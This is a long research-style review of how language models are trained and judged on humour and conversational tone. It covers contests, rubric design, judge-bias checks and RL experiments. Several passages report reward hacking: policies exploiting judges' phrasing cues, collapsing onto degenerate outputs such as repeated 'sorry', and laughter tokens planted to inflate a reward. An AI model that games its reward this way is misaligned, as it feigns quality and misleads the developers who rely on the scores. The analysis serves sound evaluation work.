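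The most ambitious test by comparison so far is a 2026 contest in SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing. Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 1*, describe it as the first shared contest for general-purpose joke writing. Systems wrote jokes in English, Spanish and Chinese and, in a separate part, captions for animated images. To discourage copying of old jokes, the organisers required each joke to relate to a recent headline or include two words that rarely occur together. They supplied no labelled examples.

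In the MWAHAHA contest, voters saw two jokes written for the same prompt and chose the funnier. According to the contest's *Results* page, anyone on the internet could vote, and the organisers added paid raters. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and reported the scores on a scale similar to chess's Elo ratings. They also resampled the votes to estimate the uncertainty, and gave systems the same rank when the votes showed no clear difference between them.

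Most of the 37 teams that submitted systems gained little or nothing from elaborate methods. The organisers' baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts, tied for first in every part. *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Šuppa, Ondrejová and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that planned a joke, wrote 12 versions, criticised them and picked one. Tikhonov and Ivanov's system wrote 50 candidates and chose the one their model of an audience ranked highest.

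| System | English | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 1081 | 1140 | 1053 |
| Šuppa and colleagues | 1045 | 1182 | 1045 |
| Tikhonov and Ivanov | 1041 | 1091 | 1081 |

Tikhonov and Ivanov were therefore in a nine-way tie for first place in English, and they scored 40 points below the baseline. On the usual Elo scale, a 40-point lead means winning about 56% of battles, and there were too few votes to establish a difference that small. In Chinese they tied for first and scored above the baseline, and in Spanish they ranked second.

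The result is only weak evidence about whether modelling an audience works. Tikhonov and Ivanov had planned to learn the contest voters' taste from a trial round, but the way the contest ran didn't allow it. They used preferences from Humor Arena instead, so their system chose jokes to suit a different audience from the one that voted. Their tests had already shown that preferences can transfer poorly between audiences.

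### One audience or several

Suppose half the raters like dry jokes and the other half like absurd ones. They all compare a dry joke, an absurd joke and a mild pun for the eleven-hours message. Each half picks its favourite over the pun 70% of the time, and picks the pun over the other half's favourite 95% of the time.

| Choice | Raters who like dry jokes | Raters who like absurd jokes | All raters |
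|---|---|---|---|
| Pun over dry joke | 30% | 95% | 62.5% |
| Pun over absurd joke | 95% | 30% | 62.5% |

The pun wins both pooled comparisons with 62.5% of the votes. This gives it a Bradley–Terry lead of $\ln(0.625/0.375)$, or about 0.51 points, over each of the other jokes. A policy trained on this reward will learn to make mild puns, even though the pun is neither group's favourite. Collecting more votes would make the 62.5% estimate more precise but would not fix this problem.

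If the system knows nothing about the next user, the pun is a sensible choice, because a random user would pick it over either alternative more often than not. But if the system could have known more, the pun is a worse choice than giving each user the joke that suits them, which users would pick over the pun 70% of the time.

A developer could train a separate reward model for each group. For the raters who like dry jokes, the dry joke leads the pun by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85 points, and the absurd joke trails the pun by $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, about 2.94. These positions are reversed in the other group, so averaging the two groups' rewards would give the dry joke a score of $(0.85 - 2.94)/2$, or about −1.05, relative to the pun. That is roughly double the pun's lead under a single model trained on both groups. Separate rewards help only if the system can identify which group a user belongs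 to.

If the system guesses the user's group correctly with probability $q$, the user prefers the tailored joke to the mild pun with probability $0.7q + 0.05(1-q)$. This exceeds one half only when $q$ is above about 69%. For the tailored joke to earn a higher average reward than the pun, the guess must be right about 78% of the time, because the reward penalises a badly misplaced joke more heavily than a count of wins does.

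In *Crossing the Line*, Meaney (2020) argued that researchers should collect demographic information about raters and group humour ratings accordingly. But each group then needs enough votes of its own. With 100 votes on a pair, the standard error of the winning percentage is at most 5 points. If those votes are split evenly among ten groups, the maximum rises to about 16 points within each group, which is enough to hide most real preferences.

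Such data are also sensitive and often missing. Fettach and colleagues used an optional survey that covered gender, sexual orientation, race, political ideology and location, and half of the sampled rounds had no player identifier. Among the 824 players they could identify, the rate at which the models matched human choices didn't clearly differ between groups, but the sample was too small to rule out finer differences. Equal match rates also wouldn't show that the groups share a sense of humour, since a model can be equally bad at predicting two different tastes.

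A developer can condition the reward on the user instead of sorting people into groups, by giving the reward model a description of the user or a record of their past choices. The simplest version is a persona prompt, which tells a judge model to imagine being a certain kind of person. Zhou and colleagues tried nine, including a lawyer who had grown up with *The New Yorker*. On only 200 pairs, the best persona raised GPT-4o's agreement with the magazine's voters from 73.5% to 76.5%, but every persona lowered o3-mini's score. GPT-4o reached 82.4% on the full test after fine-tuning on 5,580 pairs from the voters' rankings, with explanations of the jokes. This is good evidence that a model can learn one audience's taste from that audience's choices, but it doesn't show that a model can learn an individual's taste, and few users will ever make thousands of comparisons.

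In the example with two groups, a single choice would reveal a lot about a user's taste. A user who picks the dry joke over the pun has a 93% chance of belonging to the group that likes dry jokes, because 70% of that group would make this choice and only 5% of the other group would. Real tastes don't divide so neatly, and a new user has no history. A record of someone's reactions can also reveal more than their sense of humour. In McGraw and Warren's church study, people who never went to church were more likely to be amused, so a log of what amused someone is weak evidence about their religion. The current conversation is a less intrusive source. The eleven-hours message is itself a dry joke, so the system can infer something about its writer without a stored profile.

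A developer who can't personalise the reward still benefits from recording how far raters disagree. In *SemEval 2021 Task 7*, Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021) had 20 people rate each of 10,000 texts, and asked competing systems to predict which texts would receive widely varying humour ratings. The systems did worse at this than at detecting humour. Collecting the data is also expensive, because each text needs many raters. With fewer raters per text, the same 200,000 ratings could have covered many more texts.

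In comparisons, a winning percentage alone, such as the 60% vote for the git joke, doesn't show whether raters fall into two camps or all share a slight preference. To find out, the developer needs several votes from each rater and a way to link them. Suppose everyone compares the pun with the dry joke and then with the absurd one. If all raters share a slight preference and each vote is independent, about 39% will pick the pun both times, compared with only 28.5% if there are two camps. A random identifier for each rater is enough to link the votes, so the developer doesn't need to ask about age, race or politics.

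## Writing the rubric and checking the judge

Even with the right raters, a developer can't have people score every reply. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the AI company Reflection generated more than 100 million attempts at tasks and conversations while training its model Beam. At that scale, a judge model has to do nearly all the scoring, and people's ratings are used mainly to set up and check the judge. The developer needs to give the judge instructions precise enough to apply, and to find out whether its scores reflect what people meant by the quality being scored.

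### From an adjective to criteria

Suppose the judge's only instruction is "Prefer the warmer reply." The judge then has to supply its own idea of warmth, and it could easily choose the stock sympathy, which is full of words that go with warmth. A rubric replaces the adjective with questions that the judge can answer by reading the exchange. For the eleven-hours message, it might look like this:

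| Criterion | Git joke | Stock sympathy | Flat reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the news that the code works | Yes | No | Yes |
| Treats "my will to live" as a joke | Yes | No | No |
| Assumes no feeling that the user hasn't expressed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is no longer than three sentences | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 4 | 1 | 3 |

For professional tasks such as preparing reports and spreadsheets, Reflection screened its rubrics for gaps, overlaps and badly chosen weights, and checked that each criterion tested one thing the judge could observe. The same checks are useful here. "Warm and concise" would be a poor criterion because a reply can be one without the other, and separate criteria for "supportive" and "understanding" would probably credit the same sentence twice.

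The second criterion is right only because nothing in the conversation suggests that the user means the phrase literally. A rubric this specific therefore fits only one conversation, and a developer has to write a new one, or at least revise it, for the next.

Even a good rubric gives the same score to two jokes that both meet all its criteria. "Congratulations. Most wills to live take at least a weekend to compile" would also score 4. Adding "is funny" as a fifth criterion would return to the original problem of asking the judge to decide what is funny.

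Criteria that the judge can assess only from a reply's wording are especially easy to exploit. Reflection first used five reward levels when training Beam to admit what it didn't know, with confident correct answers at the top and hedged ones nearer the middle. The judge inferred confidence from phrasing, and the policy learned to exploit this. Reflection then switched to three levels, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. A criterion such as "shows empathy" has the same weakness, since a policy can learn the phrases without getting better at reading the user's mood.

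### Detailed rules or broad principles

OpenAI has moved between these approaches in its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. An earlier version (OpenAI, 2025) had a long chapter on style that paired approved and rejected replies to the same message. In one example, a user writes that their father died last year and that their friends seem tired of hearing about it. The approved reply acknowledges the grief and suggests other outlets, while the rejected one tells the user to keep dwelling on it or move on. In another, a user has just got into law school. The approved reply celebrates, while the rejected one congratulates them but immediately asks whether they are ready for the work.

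Some examples pair the approved reply with two rejected ones that make opposite mistakes. When a user asks how apps agree on encryption keys, one rejected answer is accurate but dry, and the other gushes about a "mathematical dance". Showing both helps because a judge given only the dry answer might always score more enthusiastic replies higher.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the aim is good judgement in situations that a model's instructions don't explicitly address. OpenAI also removed most of the detailed style guidance. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that it did so because preferences vary with language, culture and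 the individual, and a user's feedback and context are the evidence of what they prefer.

That reasoning suits qualities that depend on the recipient. The approved law-school reply opens with "Yessss congrats!", which matches the way that user writes but would annoy many others. But relying on feedback also carries a risk, as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 showed. The new version of the Model Spec keeps some firmer defaults. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) gives objectivity as an example. Users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear.

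In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi finds the new document much like the old one but objects to some of the cuts, including the sections "love humanity" and "be curious", which thezvi considers more than matters of style. thezvi also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Rubrics can have the same fault. An example that contrasts a kind reply with a rude one won't help a judge choose between the git joke and a slightly worse joke.

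A judge told only that a reply should show care has little basis for ranking the git joke above the flat reply. OpenAI had a similar problem when it tested models against the Spec. It explains on its alignment blog that the Spec should in theory be enough for a model that grades replies, but that adding a short rubric for each prompt made the grades more accurate. Each rubric covers only the crux of its prompt. Under one rubric, the ideal response is a single haiku and anything else fails. Models helped write the prompts and rubrics, and at least one researcher reviewed each prompt by hand.

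The October update is therefore weak evidence against detailed rubrics for training. OpenAI removed general style rules from a public document, and a general rule can be wrong for a particular user even when a criterion written for that user's message is right. It is sensible to give the judge a few broad principles, add specific criteria for each prompt, and keep paired examples like those from 2025 for testing the judge.

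### Turning verdicts into a reward

In pointwise scoring, the judge scores one reply at a time, and in pairwise scoring it picks the better of two. To avoid comparing every possible pair, developers often have the judge compare each reply with an anchor, a fixed reply to the same message.

The anchor sets the difficulty, and the most useful anchor is one that the policy beats some of the time. If the anchor for the eleven-hours message is the stock sympathetic reply, almost any decent joke will beat it. Every reply in the group may then earn the top reward, which leaves GRPO with no signal because it learns only from reward differences within a group. An anchor that always wins causes the same problem.

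When the judge marks several criteria separately, the developer has to combine the marks. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*, used a weighted sum. Their judge scores a supportive reply from 0 to 5 for empathy ($E$), information quality ($I$), human-like naturalness ($H$) and how well its support strategy works ($S$). The reward is

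$$r = \frac{0.1E + 0.1I + 0.1H + 0.2S}{2.5}$$

The division puts the result between 0 and 1. A reply that scores 4 on everything earns 0.8, and so does a reply with no empathy and full marks for the rest, which is odd for a system meant to comfort people. Any weighted sum lets high scores on some criteria make up for a low score on another, and changing the weights only changes how high those other scores must be.

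An all-or-nothing reward prevents such trades by giving 1 if the reply meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. Reflection used this reward to train Beam on prompts with an average of about 22 simultaneous requirements. It produced more replies that met every requirement than either averaging the criteria or mixing partial credit with the all-or-nothing reward.

Rewarding only replies that meet every criterion works less well when the policy is weak or the judge is unreliable. If a policy meets each of 22 criteria 80% of the time, independently, fewer than 1% of its replies meet all of them, so in most groups every reply scores zero. If the judge wrongly fails a satisfied criterion 3% of the time, a reply that meets all 22 earns the reward only about half the time. Such mistakes are probably rarer for "mentions the deadline" than for "has a suitable tone".

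For its professional tasks, Reflection used an approach in between. The judge marked each criterion separately, with larger weights for the points that mattered most in practice and penalties for undesirable results. A submission earned 1 if its total reached a threshold and 0 otherwise.

For jokes, it seems reasonable to first reject replies that fail a few strict criteria, such as not joking about real distress, and then compare the rest with an anchor. The criteria limit the damage from a bad joke, and the comparison ranks the remaining replies, which a checklist can't do.

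### How Reflection trained Beam's conversation

Reflection built Beam mainly for coding and reasoning. It trained a separate specialist model for conversation, safety and following instructions, then combined it with the coding and reasoning model. The conversational training is unusually well documented, from the first human ratings to a final check with people.

The team began by dividing conversational quality into nine attributes.

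| Attribute | What a good reply does |
|---|---|
| Safety | Handles sensitive material responsibly without refusing too readily |
| Correctness | Gives accurate information with suitable confidence |
| Constraint following | Keeps to explicit limits and formats |
| Intent understanding | Grasps what the user wants, including needs they haven't stated |
| Coverage | Deals with every relevant part in enough depth |
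| Proactivity | Anticipates needs without overstepping |
| Focus | Avoids tangents, filler and repetition |
| Clarity | Follows a logical order without too much formatting |
| Tone | Suits the context without being robotic, preachy, sycophantic or condescending |

Tone is the attribute most closely related to humour and warmth, and its definition is mostly a list of faults. That makes the definition easier to apply, because people can agree that a reply is preachy without agreeing on the ideal voice. But a reply can avoid all four faults and still be dull. A judge using this definition might mark the flat reply to the eleven-hours message down slightly for sounding robotic, and would have no basis for rewarding the git joke for being funny.

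Every two weeks, Reflection collected human labels on 200–300 prompts, using replies from its latest model versions and from comparable outside models. Annotators rated each reply on a five-point scale for each attribute and compared it with an anchor. Five people labelled each pair, and the team averaged the three labels that agreed most.

Dropping two of the five ratings removes careless ones, which helps when raters are judging whether an answer is complete, but it would be risky for humour. Suppose five people rate a joke 5, 5, 4, 1 and 1. The three closest ratings average 4.7, while all five average 3.2, so a joke that two people strongly disliked would go into the data as a clear success.

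The team then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method for finding hidden quantities that could explain why ratings rise and fall together. They found one dominant "quality" factor, which had a correlation of 0.95 with overall preference (1 would be perfect). This supports using the Bradley–Terry rule, which gives each reply a single score. It also means that the nine attribute ratings carried less separate information than their number suggests. Raters who liked a reply may have marked it up on everything, so a high mark for tone may partly reflect how good they thought the reply was overall.

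The attributes' relative weights still changed as the model improved. Coverage mattered most when people compared the early, weaker versions, and focus became more important later. This is probably because early replies left things out, whereas later ones were mostly complete but had padding that annoyed people. A rubric with weights fixed at the start would have kept rewarding added material after people had begun to want less of it.

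#### Two judges

Reflection used the labels to calibrate two judges. One compared Beam and other models with six anchor models, ranging from weak to strong, on 455 open-ended prompts in an internal arena. The team automatically tried many versions of this judge's instructions and kept those whose verdicts best matched a subset of the human labels. A Bradley–Terry model turned the verdicts into Elo scores, with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 fixed at 1,000.

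The other judge supplied the reward during training. It compared each of Beam's replies with an anchor reply under the nine-attribute rubric and chose one of five levels, from strongly worse to strongly better, which the team mapped onto a scale from 0 to 1. Anchors from weak models were too easy to beat from the start, and those from mid-sized models had become too easy by the end. The team also checked the anchors for false and outdated claims and dropped the 2.6% of prompts for which no candidate anchor passed.

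Pairwise verdicts worked better than pointwise scores, which squeezed each group of replies into about a quarter of the reward range. GRPO's division by the spread would stretch the scores out again, but it would stretch the judge's errors too. If the judge is typically wrong by 0.05, the error is a sixteenth of the span when the replies cover 0.8 of the scale, but a quarter when they cover only 0.2. An anchor reply probably helps because the judge can look for differences between it and the reply being judged. Without an anchor, the judge could give 0.7 to almost any competent reply.

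The team also tried replacing the judge's stated verdict with the raw numbers behind its preference. These numbers tended to be extreme, so replies that were barely better than the anchor, or no better at all, earned nearly the maximum reward. The five-level verdict kept "slightly better" distinct from "much better".

#### A collapse, a plateau and a match

With the first version of this recipe, Beam's arena score peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. Reflection used stronger judges and anchors in the second version, but the score levelled off early. After the team fixed further reward hacks, the score rose throughout training and finished above all earlier runs. The fixes included penalties for length and for other habits, such as needless follow-up questions.

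The arena revealed the collapse because its judge was separate from the one that gave the rewards. But the two weren't fully independent, since Reflection had calibrated both on human labels for the same nine attributes. A fault in those labels could have skewed both judges' scores.

Some of the improvement also came from supervised fine-tuning rather than the judges. Successive rounds of it raised the arena score before reinforcement learning by about 100 points, and the implied win rate against GLM-5.2 from roughly 24% to 37%. Rewriting the reasoning in the fine-tuning examples to be shorter and less formulaic left the starting score unchanged, but the score then rose much faster under the same reinforcement learning.

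Beam finished at about 1,044 in the arena, and its rating there predicted that it would beat GLM-5.2 in 56.5% of comparisons. Human raters preferred Beam in 56.3%. This is good evidence that the arena ratings weren't badly inflated by the end of training, which was a concern after the first recipe collapsed. The match is probably this close partly by luck, since sampling error alone would be around 3 percentage points if the human test was about the size of the regular batches.

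A judge can also match the overall win rate without agreeing with people on individual replies. One that chose Beam on a random 56% of prompts would predict the overall win rate very well but agree with people on only about half the prompts. Reflection had separate evidence that the judge agreed with people on individual pairs. A developer who borrows the method needs evidence of agreement on both the overall win rate and individual pairs.

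For humour and emotional resonance, the main limitation is the choice of prompts. The team trained on general-knowledge and advice questions, and cut each conversation down to the user's first message. The results therefore show that this approach can improve ordinary answers, but give little evidence about whether the judge can recognise a good joke or a comforting reply to someone in distress, or notice in the tenth message that the mood has changed.

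### Testing what the judge measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is named after. A judge's "tone" score could have poor construct validity even if it predicted overall preference well, because it might mostly reflect correctness or length. A developer can check for this before training.

#### Agreement and its ceiling

The obvious way to check a judge is to measure how often it agrees with people. People also disagree with each other, so developers compare this figure with the rate at which two people agree, often called the human ceiling. Reflection's arena judge exceeded that rate.

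Exceeding the ceiling is not very impressive, because a judge can do it just by predicting which reply is more popular, while each rater is giving a personal preference. Suppose that on every pair, each rater independently has an 80% chance of choosing the more popular reply. Two raters will then agree 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), but a judge that always picks the popular reply will agree with each of them 80% of the time. For humour, such a judge could reliably pick the mild pun that offends nobody but fail to find the joke that a particular user would love.

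The labels for this check should be different from those used to choose the judge's instructions, because when a developer tries a hundred versions and keeps the best, some of its advantage on those labels is luck. The test set should also resemble the intended use, because a judge whose ratings match people's on tax advice may not match them on teasing.

#### Replies that ought to fail

A known-bad control is a reply that plainly lacks the quality but might fool the judge. Reflection ran a version of this check on Beam's tool-use tasks. Where it had a model solution, it confirmed that the solution scored 1 and that doing nothing scored 0. For the professional tasks, it gave the rubric to an attacking model, which looked for ways to earn credit without doing the work. One judge then marked the result against the rubric, while another checked whether it achieved the underlying goal. If the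 judges disagreed, the rubric might be exploitable.

To test the judge on conversation, the developer could paste "Your feelings are completely valid" under a hundred unrelated messages and count how often the judge rates it as empathetic. The developer could also put the git joke under a message about a bereavement. It is still a well-written joke, so a judge that gives it a high mark for humour is scoring the text without considering the recipient. The rejected replies from the 2025 Model Spec would also make useful controls, especially those that fail by being too eager.

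Small edits can test whether the judge scores each quality separately. If the developer rewrites a correct answer in a condescending voice, the tone score should fall and the correctness score should stay about the same. If both fall equally, the judge may be repeating one overall score for every quality, as Beam's human raters seem partly to have done.

#### Position in the pair

Some judges favour whichever reply comes first. To measure this, the developer shows the judge each pair twice, with the order swapped, and counts how often the verdict changes. An unbiased judge would pick the first reply in half of its verdicts, not counting ties. In *Cards Against LLMs*, reshuffling the cards often changed a model's pick.

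Reflection dealt with position bias in training by fixing the order for each prompt, so that Beam's replies in a group either all came first or all came second. If the judge adds 0.1 to the score of whichever reply comes first, and all four of Beam's replies in a group come first, the group's average also rises by 0.1 and the advantages don't change. If only two of four equally good replies came first, those two would get an advantage of +1 and the others −1.

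The bias cancels exactly only when it is the same for every reply. A bias strong enough to push all four replies to the top level would erase the real differences between them. The bias also doesn't cancel in a win rate, which has no group average to subtract, so evaluations still need to judge each pair in both orders.

#### Length

Beam's reward model preferred longer replies, and Reflection subtracted a penalty proportional to the length of the final answer. A developer can estimate this preference by adding empty sentences to a reply and measuring how much the score changes. If 20 empty words raise the score by 0.02, a penalty of 0.001 per word cancels the gain.

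But the same penalty takes 0.1 from the score of a reply that needs another 100 words. Someone describing a painful breakup might value those words, though someone sharing a joke probably wouldn't. A penalty tuned on advice questions could make a model funnier but less comforting, so the developer should repeat the test on each kind of conversation.

#### The judge's own style

A judge may also favour replies that sound like its own. To detect this, the developer needs pairs in which one reply comes from the judge's model family and people have already chosen between the two. If people choose that family's replies 50% of the time and the judge chooses them 62% of the time, the 12-point difference suggests a bias. Without the human choices, the developer couldn't tell whether the judge was biased or that family's replies were better.

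Reflection guarded against this when it generated professional tasks for Beam. The model that wrote the tasks and the judge that first approved them belonged to the same family, so the team added a second judge from another family, which kept only about 42% of the tasks the first judge had approved. The second judge was looking for particular defects, so shared taste can't explain every rejection. Still, the figure shows that a judge from another family can find problems in many tasks that a judge from the writer's own family approved.

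Using a judge from a second model family doesn't fully solve the problem of judging humour. Models from different companies can share the same biases, as they did in *Cards Against LLMs*, and only new human choices can show that two judges that agree are both wrong.

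## Rewarding humour

A judge can pass every check before training and still reward the wrong jokes once a policy is trained on its scores. A 2025 blog experiment, which *Comedic Fool's Gold* (Larson, 2026) cites as a precedent, shows how quickly this can happen. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote jokes, GPT-4.1 scored them, and GRPO made the high-scoring jokes more likely. A run took about half an hour.

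### Learning one judge's taste

The experimenters first prompted GPT-4.1 to rate how funny each joke was from 1 to 5, and the policy produced one classic joke after another. They then wrote a more detailed rubric that also rewarded originality. Scores rose, and most jokes became absurd, often with a "bonus joke" at the end. One of these endings involved a tiny alien spaceship, and GPT-4.1 gave the joke 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality.

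Originality seemed to count for too much, so the third prompt asked the judge for a single humour score that took originality into account. Scores rose again but never exceeded 9 out of 10. One of the top two jokes was about a timeshare in hell, and the judge seemed to favour jokes about the devil swindling people so strongly that the experimenters restarted training from an earlier version of the policy. After a few more hours, the policy was aiming for jokes that were absurd or "oddly profound", which no prompt had requested. The experimenters concluded that it had learned GPT-4.1's preferences, and they didn't find the resulting jokes funny.

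Readers of the post proposed repairs, mostly to the judge:

- tell the judge that it will see many jokes, good and bad, and ask for complete honesty
- show it examples of jokes with suitable scores
- give known jokes zero instead of awarding marks for originality
- have it rank several jokes instead of scoring each one
- average the scores of three different models
- ask it to play a particular comedian, or replace GPT-4.1 altogether

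Asking for honesty had mixed results. When one reader did so, Claude 3.7 lowered its score for a rambling joke from 6 to 3 and described the joke's faults accurately. When another reader tried something similar, Claude identified the joke as disjointed but still gave it 7.

Giving known jokes a reward of zero looks more promising, because a new joke earns nothing extra for being stranger. Averaging three judges' scores helps only where their tastes differ, and the tastes of the models in *Cards Against LLMs* overlapped considerably. The reader who suggested averaging also worried that jokes designed by committee would be bad.

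One reader tried a stricter rule that required everything before the last sentence to be setup. Under this rule, o4-mini wrote a long story about analysing wheat proteins and yeast, ending with the narrator looking for their family history in a sourdough starter. The story had the structure of a joke, which was all the rule could check, but the reader couldn't work out what it meant. GPT-4o and Claude both rated it above the most popular joke ever posted to a Reddit forum for clean jokes.

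The developer of *jokegen2-1t-rl*, a version of Kimi K2 Thinking, split "funny" into four rubrics: specificity, turn, compression and commitment. A further rubric forbids signalling laughter, explaining the joke, hedging and typical AI phrasing. The developer says that without this rubric, the model would learn to add something like "lmao" to everything. Larson measured how much reward a model could gain from such a habit.

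### Jokes in an office conversation

Larson wanted a model that could be good-humoured while working on something else. In each session, the policy talked to a second model about a shared office task, such as sorting a supply closet or debugging a spreadsheet. The policy's instructions were to reply naturally in one or two sentences, and they didn't mention jokes. On scheduled turns, the second model grumbled, cursed, cracked a joke, poked fun at the policy or mentioned something strange.

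One candidate reward was based on the idea that a witty reply is unexpected but makes sense. A model predicted an ordinary next reply, then one with a twist. An embedding model converted both predictions and the policy's actual reply into lists of numbers, which are closer together for texts with similar meanings. To pass this "surprise gate", a reply had to depart from the ordinary prediction and lie closer to the one with a twist.

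Larson tested the gate on 50 witty replies and on 50 real replies with their words in random order. It passed 12 of the witty replies and 13 of the shuffled ones. A shuffled reply keeps all its words, so the embedding model probably places it near the original. A separate fluency score, based on the probability a chat model assigns to the text, perfectly distinguished the real replies from the shuffled ones in this set.

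That wasn't enough to justify using the gate, which had also failed checks on whether it agreed with adjudicators and whether it gave a useful signal among replies in the same group. A later version with a fluency screen blocked the shuffled text but also rejected some witty replies, and it failed the same checks. Larson adopted neither version. A fluency screen perhaps can't avoid rejecting some witty replies, because a good joke is often improbable text.

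### Rewarding predicted laughter

The reward that Larson did adopt relies on a prediction of how an audience would react. After each of the policy's replies, an audience model continues the conversation as the other participant. The humour score depends on the probability that this continuation begins with laughter. If $L$ is the natural logarithm of that probability, the score for one reply is

$$\frac{\max(L + 18.4,\ 0)}{18.4}$$

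and the session's humour score $T$ is the average over its replies. A value of $L = -18.4$ corresponds to a probability of about one in 100 million. A reply scores 0 at or below that level, and 1 if laughter is certain. In the evaluation of the first training run, $L$ averaged about −14.3, or roughly six chances in 10 million. The reward therefore depends on differences between very small probabilities.

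Larson then added "Haha!" to the end of the policy's replies in 500 stored conversations. This raised $L$ by an average of 6.36 nats, which multiplies the probability of laughter by almost 600. On the humour scale, the increase is $6.36/18.4$, or about 0.35, if the score isn't clipped at zero. The target gain for a whole training run was 0.015. A single "Haha!" in a conversation with ten replies would add about 0.035 to the average, more than twice that target.

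The first fix removed laughter from the policy's replies, but only in the copy that the audience model reads. The partner's laughter stayed in, and it also raised the score. If the partner laughs at the policy's third reply, the audience model is more likely to predict laughter after the fourth, even if that reply isn't funny. Larson scored the same conversations with and without the partner's laughter, and found that the laughter added about 0.10 to the humour score of a reply that came after it. Where the partner hadn't laughed, removing laughter made almost no difference.

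Partner laughter was also the strongest observable predictor of which conversations in a training group got higher humour scores. Together, the 19 features Larson measured explained about 10% of the variation in scores within groups, and features of the policy's own replies explained only 1.2%. Much of what the reward measured was apparently outside the policy's control, although the policy may have influenced the scores in ways these features missed.

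The revised scorer removes laughter from both speakers. This cut the gain from "Haha!", "lol" and six similar cues to nearly zero. It missed the emoticon "xD" and three emoji, which each still added 4.4 to 5.6 nats, and "(laughs)" still added about 2. "Nice!" added 1.19 nats before the revision, and a laughter filter wouldn't remove that gain, so the reward may favour ordinary cheerfulness as well as wit.

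These were all planted probes rather than tricks the policy found. In roughly 150,000 replies from training and evaluation, the most common of the four missed cues appeared at most 15 times per 16,000 replies. The probes show what a policy could exploit if it trained for longer or explored more widely. Removing laughter can also remove part of what makes a reply enjoyable, though Larson didn't test whether laughter contributed to enjoyment.

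### Three runs and a better total

Larson trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a medium-sized open model, with GRPO in three successive runs, each starting from the model that the last one had produced. The training reward was a weighted sum of humour, staying on topic and not repeating earlier replies, with penalties for certain formatting faults. For evaluation, Larson compared each trained model with the original on the same scenarios, using the score

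$$C = F(1-S)(1+0.5T)B$$

Here $F$ is the share of replies that stay on topic, $S$ is the session's highest self-repetition score, and $T$ is the humour score. $B$ is 0 if any reply contains Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters or text between asterisks, and 1 otherwise.

| Run | Weight on humour in training | Change in $C$ | Change in $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | +0.059 | Almost none |
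| Second | 0.6 | +0.026 | +0.0032 |
| Third | 0.6 | +0.090 | +0.0092 |
| Third, first repeat of the evaluation | 0.6 | +0.095 | +0.0148 |
| Third, second repeat of the evaluation | 0.6 | +0.109 | +0.0086 |

The third run was the first to train with the revised scorer, and it also changed more of the model's parameters. Its total score rose convincingly, but its humour gain fell short of the 0.015 target in all three evaluations, once by only 0.0002. When Larson rescored the second run's conversations with the revised scorer, that run's humour gain fell from 0.0032 to 0.0001.

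The formula makes such a result easy to get. Suppose a session stays on topic and has no formatting faults, so $F = B = 1$, and humour $S$ and repetition $T$ are both 0.2. Then $C = 0.8 \times 1.1 = 0.88$. Raising humour by 0.1 gives $0.8 \times 1.15 = 0.92$, a gain of 0.04. Cutting repetition by 0.1 gives $0.9 \times 1.1 = 0.99$, a gain of 0.11. A session with no humour or repetition would score 1, higher than all three.

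In the third run's main evaluation, the number of sessions that scored zero fell from 184 to 110 out of 1,000. The other sessions averaged about 0.8 before training, so having fewer zeros accounts for roughly 0.059 of the 0.090 gain in $C$. The gain therefore came mainly from the policy more reliably avoiding replies that ruined a session, which is useful but is not a rise in humour. Humour directly contributed only about 0.005, because $T$ rose by 0.0092 and the formula halves it. That rise in $T$ is about 0.17 nats, so the probability of laughter increased by around 18% from its very low starting point.

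Noise may partly explain why humour changed so little. With 200 requests running at once, the audience model's scores for the same conversation typically differed by 1.4 to 1.7 nats. If the errors are independent, two equally funny ten-reply conversations would differ by about 0.025 in $T$, more than the target gain. GRPO would magnify such differences because it divides by the group's spread. Training used 24 requests at once, however, so the noise there could have been smaller.

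No humans rated these conversations for the evaluation, so the results can't show whether the third model is funnier to talk to. They also don't rule out teaching conversational humour with reinforcement learning, because Larson tried only one model family and one main measure of amusement, with 200 training steps per run.

### Surprise without a point

Larson's surprise gate drew on the theory that a joke sets up an incongruity and then resolves it. Lange's master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals* (2026), based a different reward on the same theory. Lange trained Qwen3-4B to write captions for *New Yorker* cartoons, first by having it imitate the best human captions and then with GRPO.

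The reward had two parts. The first was a score from a humour judge trained on the contest's votes. The second combined the caption's originality, measured by how improbable it was for the model before GRPO, with its relevance, measured by how easily that model could recover the cartoon's description from the caption. The hope was that captions that were surprising but still fitted the cartoon would tend to have an incongruity that made sense.

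GRPO didn't make the captions funnier. At a low learning rate, over 70% of them were identical to the ones the model wrote before GRPO. Raising the learning rate increased the humour judge's scores in some runs, but the model ended up writing the same string for every test cartoon. In some runs that string was "sorry" repeated, and the judge scored it above real captions. Lange tried larger groups, different penalties and other training algorithms, but none solved the problem. The same GRPO code did increase a simple reward for writing at least five characters, which suggests that the humour reward was at fault.

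A parallel experiment, in which the task was to make a news headline funny by changing one word, shows what the judge had missed. In a headline about Puerto Rican migration shaping Florida politics, someone had replaced "Florida" with "tree". People rated the edit 0.4 out of 3, while the judge predicted 2.94. Another edit replaced "Coke" with "comb" in a headline about a butler bringing Donald Trump a Coke when he presses a red button. People rated that one 2.6, but the judge predicted only 0.23. "Tree politics" is unexpected but makes no sense, whereas the comb makes sense to anyone who knows the jokes about Trump's hair.

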